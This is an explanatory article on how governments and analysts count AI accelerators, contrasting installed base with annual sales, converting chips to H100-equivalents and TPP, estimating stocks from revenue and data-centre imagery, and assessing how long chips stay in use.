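# Installed Base versus Annual Sales in Tracking AI Accelerators for Governance

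## What is being counted, and why governments count it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which make up most of the work in a modern AI model. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game chips). Google designs the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Huawei makes the Ascend series in China. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates supply much of the public data on the subject.

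Companies and countries need a great many AI accelerators to build the most capable AI systems, so governments have begun to govern AI through these chips, which requires counting them. They can count the accelerators in use on a given date, which is a stock, or those newly sold over a year, which is a flow. The two figures can differ widely, and a government that confuses them may misjudge how much computing power a rival has or whether a rule is working.

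### Why chips are easier to count than data or algorithms

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and nobody can say how many copies exist. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. They argue that hardware is different because large installations are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, the chip's datasheet gives its performance, and very few firms make such chips.

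The concentration of the supply chain matters most for counting, because somebody who could read the order books of a handful of companies would know fairly well how many accelerators leave the factory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make most of the high-speed memory in the chips. Huawei is the main exception. It lost access to TSMC under US export controls and now uses a separate supply chain. Its Ascend series made up about 6% of chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

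The high price of AI accelerators also makes them easier to count, because sales leave invoices and buyers keep track of what they own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. For the newer GB200, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU.

The data centres that house these chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the flagship Hopper chip, at Amazon's cloud business. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. At Huang's average price, the processors alone would cost half a billion dollars. Newer sites are far bigger. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at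 about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion.

A full census would still be hard. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who found the building still wouldn't know what was running inside it. Chips are easiest to count as they leave the factory, and counting gets harder as ownership spreads out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves more than a quarter with other owners.

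### Installed base, annual sales and cumulative sales

The installed base is the accelerators in use at a given date. Annual sales are the accelerators delivered to buyers during a year. Cumulative sales are all the accelerators sold since some starting date, including those no longer in use.

A hypothetical country starts with no accelerators and buys 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. At the end of the third year it retires 50 of the oldest, or permanently takes them out of use, because they have failed or are no longer economical to run.

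| Year | Annual sales | Cumulative sales | Retired | Installed base at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 50 | 650 |

So the same country, on the same day, has a figure of 400, 700 or 650, depending on what is counted. Suppose that its suppliers ban all exports to it at the start of the fourth year. Annual sales drop to zero, but the installed base is still 650, and the country's laboratories can train the same models in January that they could train in December. The ban has stopped growth, and retirements will slowly reduce the installed base, but annual sales alone would make the ban look like a complete success.

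A neighbour that bought nothing for two years and then 400 chips in the third would match the country's annual sales for that year, but its installed base would be 400 chips, against the country's 650.

The arithmetic that links the measures is short:

installed base at the end of the year = installed base at the start + annual sales − retirements

That account is nearly complete for the world as a whole, but not for a single country, because chips also cross borders through resale and smuggling after their first sale, and the original seller's records don't include those movements.

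Since nobody has a full census, cumulative sales often stand in for the installed base. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, tracks chips that are delivered and ready to install. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. Its January 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, presented the database as a picture of "the global stock of AI compute". This is a fair shortcut while sales are growing quickly, but it overstates the worldwide installed base, because some of the chips counted have been scrapped and others still lack a building or a power connection. The second group can be large. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation, assuming a chip takes one quarter to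 get from sale to use. A longer delay would widen the difference.

### Counting chips or counting computing power

Accelerators differ so much in performance that a bare count can mislead, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. Epoch AI calculates a chip's value in H100e by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which is good enough for much AI work, and "dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping over zeros. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

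By late 2025, the two ways of counting happened to give about the same total worldwide, with roughly 20 million chips shipped and roughly 20 million H100e. The average accelerator ever sold was therefore about as powerful as an H100, though almost no single product line matches that average. Here are Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales in the first quarter of 2025, including the H20, a much weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

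| Nvidia chip | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 362,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | 329,000 | 329,000 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 521,000 | 1,316,000 | 2.5 |

The H20 made up 30% of the chips and about 3% of the computing power. Someone could therefore make Chinese purchases that quarter look large by counting chips or small by counting computing power, and either figure would be accurate.

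Time has a similar effect, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the one before. If the country with 650 chips bought H100s in the first two years and B200s in the third, its 400 new chips are worth 1,000 H100e and its 250 surviving old ones are worth 250. The new chips are then 62% of the installed base by number but 80% by computing power. The 50 retired chips are 7% of cumulative sales by number but less than 4% by computing power, which is a good part of why a database that ignores retirement can still come close to the actual installed base.

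Actual shipments show the same drift. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which works with Google to produce the TPU, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because shipments shifted to stronger models, which a count of chips alone would not show.

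H100e is based on datasheet figures, and Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability. One H100e from AMD may therefore be worth more or less than one from Google, depending on the job. The conversion works best for training, where raw calculation is usually the limit, and is less reliable for running models. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power, which H100e tracks, grew only 2.6-fold.

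US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because datasheets count each such step as two operations. In practice, then, TPP is the speed on the datasheet times the number of bits. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800, which corresponds to just under 2,000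 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

As a rough rule, a chip runs twice as fast when the numbers it processes are half as long. TPP multiplies speed by bit length to cancel this effect, so a maker cannot double a chip's score by quoting its speed at lower precision. For most chips, this also makes TPP roughly proportional to H100e, and dividing TPP by 15,800 gives a fair conversion. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 0.3 of an H100, is subject to the strictest US licence requirement whatever its other features. The H20 has a TPP of roughly 2,400.

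Analysts use H100e mainly to add up many chips, while regulators use TPP primarily to distinguish one kind of chip from another. Whether a chip exceeds the TPP threshold does not depend on how many chips the buyer already owns.

### The rules and the choice of measure

Three kinds of rule depend on such counts. Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain chips to certain places. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made case-by-case licences possible for exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, and limited how many of each product may be sent. A chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss in an international form, would record where accelerators are and who holds them. Compute thresholds put duties on developers whose models take more than a set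 amount of computation to train.

For any of these, sales have a major practical advantage. A sale has a seller, a buyer, a date and a quantity, and a government can block it. Bureau of Industry and Security rules require companies applying for a US licence to export AI chips to attach a purchase order and state the total TPP of each item. Once the chips have arrived, the government can no longer block the sale. The owner can move them, rent them out, resell them or switch them off, and officials have to ask or inspect to find out.

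Computing power for training and running AI models comes from all the accelerators in use, including those bought in earlier years. A two-year-old accelerator that still works contributes, though more slowly than a new one. A government that wants to know what a rival could build this year therefore needs to know the rival's whole installed base, of which this year's purchases are only a part. Annual purchases may be the better guide to how fast the rival is catching up, or whether last year's rule has changed anything, because when the installed base is large, its total can take a long time to show that purchases have suddenly stopped.

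Even an exact count of installed accelerators would not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best guess.

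## How sales are estimated and turned into an installed base

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter, and its executives occasionally give a round number of chips. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips sold from revenue, and then estimate how many of those chips are running. The first step is mostly accounting, but the second requires assumptions about warehouses, buildings and power supplies, on which far less information is public.

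### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's model for Nvidia starts with the compute revenue that the company reports for its data-centre division. Compute is mostly processors and the servers around them, and Nvidia reports it separately from networking, the cables and switches that connect them. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent from the compute figure to remove software and cloud services, which Nvidia includes in it.

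The researchers then divide the revenue among chip models, because an H20 sells for about a third as much as a B200. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish this split, but its executives discuss it with investors. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue the next quarter. The researchers fill in the rest from similar remarks and launch dates. To simplify, they count H200s as H100s and B100s as B200s, and treat sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero.

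Prices are harder to determine because large buyers negotiate their own. The model therefore uses a price range for each chip, drawn from press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Nvidia chip | Price range for 2025 | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | $10,000–13,000 | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.0 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 |

Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the last column gives computing power. At a middle price of $37,000, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue comes to about 297,000 chips, or roughly 750,000 H100e. The count would be 333,000 chips at the bottom of the B200 price range and 262,000 at the top, so uncertainty about price alone changes the estimate by about 12% either way.

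Estimating chip sales from revenue is uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs separately and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight GPUs, so dividing server revenue by a GPU price would overstate the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks the effect on Nvidia's total is much smaller than 38%, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble or sell most of the servers. It widened its price ranges to allow for the remaining effect.

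### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed figures of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, both counted through October and excluding China. Outside modellers can test their estimates against these figures. His slide put Blackwell at 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Here are his figures beside Epoch AI's, with the totals calculated from them.

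| Through October 2025, in millions | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 | 4.3 | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 | 2.54 | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7.0 | 6.8 | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 | 10.7 | −7% |

The model's estimate of the total number of chips is almost exactly right because its overestimate of Hopper chips nearly cancels its underestimate of Blackwell chips. The errors do not cancel in H100 equivalents (H100e), because each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s. The researchers suggest that they may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, set Blackwell prices too high, or underestimated sales of cheaper Blackwell variants.

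An error of 7% is small for an estimate that starts from published accounts and press reports. But the test is somewhat easier than it looks, because the researchers raised their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's disclosure. They estimated Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, compared with his $100 billion, and dividing their figure by his average price of $25,000 would have given 5 million GPUs. The Blackwell comparison is the fairer test, and its error is larger. The disclosure also doesn't help with the H20 and H800, the chips Nvidia designed for China, which an export-control official would most like to check.

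### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it obtains, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Broadcom executives have said that custom accelerators make up around two-thirds of that revenue, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging, then assumes that Broadcom earns a gross margin of around 60%. On that basis, a TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would imply about 50% more chips for the same revenue.

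The mix of TPU generations matters just as much. Epoch AI's table for the third quarter of 2025 lists about 780,000 TPUs, worth 0.8 million H100e. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e. An estimate based on the right number of chips but the wrong generation could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

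In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had accumulated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this on two large Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, which held perhaps a million of the chips, and on rough guesses about their share of the total. In a note in its January table, Epoch was relatively confident that shipments had passed 2 million. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million chips "landed". The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, a large error for Amazon, but correcting it lowers the world total of about 20 million H100e by only about 0.7 million. Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, because "landed" chips might be running or might still be waiting to be installed.

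For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on differing outside estimates. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI favours SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed, and uses about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is much narrower than the range of the source estimates because it reflects uncertainty about the chips' specifications and about the count around the chosen source, but very little uncertainty about which source to use.

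### From chips sold to chips running

Analysts calculate the installed base as before, but use chips installed instead of chips sold, because a chip adds no computing power until it has a server, a building and electricity. This year's base is last year's base plus chips installed minus chips retired. Analysts estimate installations by shifting sales forward in time. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, so it counts chips sold in the winter as installed in the spring.

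Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. If that applies to the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of the year, the stock began the year at a little over 5 million, and installations exceeded retirements by almost 11 million. Retirements are the least certain figure because they depend on how long chips stay in use.

The assumed delay makes a big difference when sales are growing quickly, because the newest quarter is the largest. With a delay of one quarter, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the true delay were two quarters and sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, the same sales record would mean that about 7 million were not yet running and 13 million were.

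Different kinds of evidence also reflect different stages between a chip's production and its use. TSMC packages the chip, a manufacturer builds it into a server, the seller delivers it and books the revenue, and the owner installs it and switches it on. Estimates based on TSMC's packaging capacity therefore count chips before they are delivered. Revenue can appear late. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, by the autumn of 2026, but Epoch AI points out that it had booked no Rubin sales by its quarter ending in July. Some chips also remain unsold for a time after they are produced. The Chinese designer Cambricon produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, about 10,000 fewer, according to the annual report that Epoch AI used.

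Delivered chips may have to wait for a data centre to be finished. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI expects that phase to take longer than planned. The pause doesn't prove that chips sat idle, since Microsoft could have delayed its order or sent them to another site. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, offers more direct evidence of delay. Amazon confirmed nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips there by October 2025 and planned to have a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's central estimate for late December is 714,000, more than a quarter short of the plan, though its range runs from 500,000 to the full million. Counting all the announced chips as installed would probably have overstated the installed base.

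Chips that are switched on still sit idle some of the time. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at large AI data centres is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The installed base therefore measures available computing capacity, which is greater than actual use.

### Counting from the data centres

The alternative is to locate data centers and estimate what is inside them. Epoch AI earlier compiled a list of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Its newer explorer tracks sites through construction. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

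The researchers look for sites in news reports, company statements, permits and satellite pictures. An AI data centre resembles a warehouse from above, except that it has rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and a great deal of cooling equipment. The cooling is the most useful clue, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. Epoch AI measures the fans and units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works back to the power available for the computers:

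IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. At Fairwater, however, they once mistook the cooling equipment for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They estimate that their figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

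The power then has to become a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the other equipment)

The type of chip matters a great deal here, because a building's cooling fans look the same in satellite images whichever chip it holds. A B200 has a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2.1 with its share of the other IT equipment, so a building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 48,000 of them, equivalent to 120,000 H100e. The same building could instead hold about 70,000 H100s, or 70,000 H100e.

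When a data centre's chip type hasn't been disclosed, Epoch AI infers it from its data on which company owned which chips at the time, together with the one-quarter delay. The data-centre count therefore depends partly on the sales count. Epoch AI tries to use only ownership data that doesn't itself come from data centres, but a mistake about sales or the delay can still affect both counts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between fully separate methods would be.

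The database is also incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that it covered roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power in July, with more than 60 sites. Coverage was 44% in September and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46% on 3 December. The researchers had added many sites in between, so growth in the database's total partly reflects their progress in adding sites. The coverage percentage has a wide 90% interval, from 30% to 79%, and depends on the sales database for the world total used as its denominator.

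The two methods have quite different limitations. A sales estimate includes a chip wherever it ends up, even in a small server room, but doesn't show where the chip is or whether it still works. It also leaves out accelerators from some makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that everything it doesn't track is probably less than 10% of the global stock.

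A count based on buildings gives locations, and often owners, which a regulator would need for an inspection. It can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which may add up to a lot, and sites in places where permits aren't online. The database mainly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its sites are in the United States. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The sales method is therefore better for estimating the world total, while the building count is better for locating a large part of it.

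### When the unit changes the answer

Results from both methods are usually in H100e, which doesn't account for memory. Epoch AI's table counts a B300 the same as a B200, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and its middle price in the sales model is about 16% higher. The table also counts the H200, with 141 gigabytes, the same as the H100, with 80. Buyers presumably pay for the extra memory because it is useful to them.

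It is useful mainly for running models, which is called inference. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. They often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A large model also has to be spread over many chips, which then exchange results, so the connections between them can limit speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed.

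Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, and reported that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore support, on average, about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This improvement comes from newer hardware, so measuring in H100e overstates the capacity of older chips to run agents relative to newer ones. Two countries with equal installed bases in H100e could differ considerably in how many agents they can run.

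### The world total and its error

Epoch AI estimates that more than 10 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold through 2025 were sold in 2025 alone. Most of its 90% intervals for particular chips and quarters span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction. The interval for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is narrower, at 461,000 to 638,000 chips, while the interval for the TPUv7, which was just entering production, is wider, at 24,000 to 78,000. Applying a factor of 1.5 in either direction to the total would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100e. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different chips partly cancel and the evidence is best for Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60% of the computing power.

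The computing power added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Roughly 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing at that rate, another 19 million were sold in the first nine months of 2026, bringing cumulative sales to nearly 40 million H100e by the end of September. About 31 million of those would be in operation if chips still took one quarter to get from sale to use. This is a rough extrapolation, and slower construction would reduce the number in operation but not the number sold.

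## How long accelerators stay in use

An estimate of the installed base has to subtract retired chips, so it needs a figure for how long chips last. A chip's "lifespan" can mean three different things. Its physical life ends when it fails permanently. Its economic life ends when it is no longer profitable to run, which may happen while it still works. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner writes off its cost.

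A chip leaves the installed base when its last owner switches it off for good, at the end of its physical or economic life, whichever is shorter. A chip can do just as much computing after it is fully depreciated, so its accounting life doesn't determine this date. A resold chip stays in the world's installed base if the buyer runs it. Companies disclose the accounting lives of their chips but rarely disclose how many they have scrapped.

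### Faults and dead chips

Most of the data on failures come from training runs. A large run keeps thousands of GPUs working in step, so a single fault can stop the whole job, and engineers keep count of the stoppages. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, a figure that Epoch AI uses in an older series on Nvidia's total computing power. Dividing the failures by the years of GPU time gives an annual rate:

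268 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.11, or 11 failures per 100 GPUs a year

The news site SpaceDaily put the annual failure rate at 9% in an article on the claim that AI chips last only two or three years. Many of these failures don't permanently disable the chip. Even if they all did, about half of a batch would still work after six or seven years at either rate.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, distinguishes two kinds of failure. After a "hardware-operable failure", training can resume on the same GPUs with no reset, repair or replacement. A "fatal failure" requires one of those three, so even a fatal failure may need only a reset. The share of failures that can be fixed by restarting the job ranges from 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance to 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

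Four other sets of records help to separate faults from dead chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists every interruption in a later Meta run. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a cluster of Nvidia's newer B200s. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from second-hand V100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2018, and ran it for a year. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the longest record, which comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that operated from 2012 to 2019.

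| Source | Sample and period | Events counted | Annual rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 268 GPU-related failures | 11% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs, about ten weeks | 214 interruptions from the GPU or its memory | 3% |
| Lablup | 504 B200s, 55 days | 10 GPU failures with an error code | 13% |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 used V100s, one year | 1 GPU replaced | 0.8% |
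| Min and colleagues | 19,319 GPUs, up to seven years | 4,220 failures of kinds that often led to replacement | At least 3% |

The annual rates are calculated by simple division, and the rate for the later Meta run also assumes eight GPUs per server. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day from all causes. Just under a third of the 678 interruptions came from the GPU or its memory, and another 122 came from devices on the PCIe connection, which included both storage drives and GPUs. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the annual rate to about 5%.

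The highest rate in the table, Lablup's 13%, probably includes few or no dead chips. For each of the ten error codes, Nvidia recommended resetting the GPU, rebooting the server or restarting the program. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar practice at Delta, a University of Illinois system, based on 855 days of data from 1,168 GPUs. Many serious errors needed a reset or reboot, and staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows. One fault took a server offline for 23 hours, but on average the GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. Repairable faults therefore interrupt work often but reduce the installed base very little.

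Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents over a year. Resets fixed 50, and the other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU failure is a tiny sample, and the researchers had stress-tested the chips and discarded weak ones before they began. Still, these were old chips from other people's data centres, and nearly all of them lasted another year.

The Titan supercomputer provides the best evidence on ageing because its GPUs ran for years. About 22% of the older batch failed with one of two serious faults, most commonly at around three and a half years. That is a little over 3% a year if every GPU served the full period, but many served less, so the true rate was higher. The data cover more than 30,000 GPUs in a machine that held about 18,700, so the operators evidently also replaced thousands that had not failed. Both faults were typical signs of failing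 resistors on the circuit boards, a defect that newer GPUs may not have.

*Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. That adds up to 24–60% a year, but repaired hardware goes back into service. Permanent losses are probably a few per cent a year, although direct counts are scarce and very few H100s are four years old yet.

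### When running an old chip stops paying

The argument for a short life depends much more on economics than on hardware failures. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argued in November 2025 that AI hardware has an economic life of two to three years. He estimated that depreciating it over that period would cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over 2026–2028, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025).

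Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the lifespan of AI chips at one to three years. He notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as an H100, and cites an unnamed Google architect's opinion that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. That opinion is weak evidence. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to quote an interview from a service that pays insiders by the hour to answer questions.

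Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* adds a better argument, based on electricity. Where a data centre can't get more power, every old chip uses power that a new one could use more productively. As a rough example, the 100-megawatt building described earlier could hold either 70,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s, equivalent to 120,000 H100s. If H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and B200s rented for the same price per H100e, an owner who replaced the H100s with B200s would take in about $105,000 more an hour, or $920 million a year with every chip rented all the time. The B200s would cost about $1.8 billion at $37,000 each, so the swap would pay for itself in about two years, excluding the cost of servers and installation and the proceeds from selling the H100s.

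New equipment may pay for itself even faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a whole data centre built around Nvidia's 72-GPU racks recovers its cost in about one year at on-demand rental prices. This is a good reason to buy new chips. It may also justify removing old ones if the building is short of power, but an owner with spare power can run both.

Rental prices help show whether an old chip is still worth running, since nobody can profitably rent one out for less than it costs to run. Princeton CITP reports that the price of an H100 fell from over $8 an hour at its peak to $2.10 on 17 December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. CITP considers both prices to have collapsed to operating cost plus a small margin, but electricity accounts for little of either. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses perhaps 1.7 kilowatts, which costs about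 17 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An A100 uses less. Staff, buildings and networks cost money too, but the owner saves little of that by switching off one chip. At those prices, an owner with enough power had good reason to keep a five-year-old A100 running.

The price of used chips in 2026 is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues found H100s selling for about $18,500 in March, about three and a half years after the first ones shipped. Buyers wouldn't pay that for a chip that was about to become useless. But a chip rented constantly at $2.10 an hour would bring in $18,500 in only about a year, so buyers may have expected idle hours, further price cuts or both. The *National Law Review* article cites a steeper fall, to less than half the price of a new H100 by the third year. A falling price reduces what the owner can earn from a chip, but the chip leaves the installed base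 only if the income no longer covers the cost of running it.

### Cheaper work for older chips

Nvidia and several analysts reply to Burry that old chips move to less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, a post on an investment blog, gives the example of an A100 bought in 2021 to train large models. The chip moves in 2024 to answering users who want fast replies, and by 2026 to bulk jobs where speed matters little, for a total life of six or seven years. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports a similar argument from the research firm Alpine Macro, which adds that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

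Princeton CITP doubts that there is enough low-value work to keep older chips busy. Nvidia now sells far more chips than the traditional buyers of used ones could absorb, and a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, possibly before those buyers have absorbed the previous one. The objection is reasonable, but it applies more directly to how much an old chip will earn than to whether anyone will run it.

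Whether an old chip is still worth running depends on the job. Cao and colleagues compared their V100s with H100s on language models of two sizes, at Chinese electricity prices. For the model with 8 billion parameters, power for the V100s cost about 2.5 times as much per unit of text as for the H100s, but the V100s were so cheap to buy that their total cost was still well below that of H100s. For the model with 70 billion parameters, power cost roughly 30 times as much, and the total cost over three years was about 1.5 times that of H100s. An eight-year-old design can therefore still be worth running for small models where electricity is cheap, but it may already be uneconomic for large ones.

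By Epoch AI's count, the median time from release to last known use in training a frontier model (one of the ten largest of its day) was 3.9 years for the V100 and later chip designs, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The interval starts when the design is released, so a chip bought two years later would have had only about two years of frontier training. Burry and Kshirsagar may be roughly right about that stage of a chip's life, but chips can do other work afterwards, and an installed-base estimate should include chips doing that work.

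Companies' statements about their own hardware suggest longer lives. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began selling A100s in 2020, so the oldest could have been in service for nearly six years. Goedecke acknowledges that Amazon might have been replacing failed GPUs from a stock of spares, in which case the servers would have outlived some of their chips. Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but their claims are specific, cover large fleets, and are hard to reconcile with a two-to-three-year life.

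Public supercomputers also keep their chips for a long time. GPUs at Jean Zay in France do intensive work for five to six years, busy 85–94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The US supercomputer Summit ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Research centres have less to gain from replacing chips early than companies that rent them out, so these figures may overstate how long cloud companies keep theirs.

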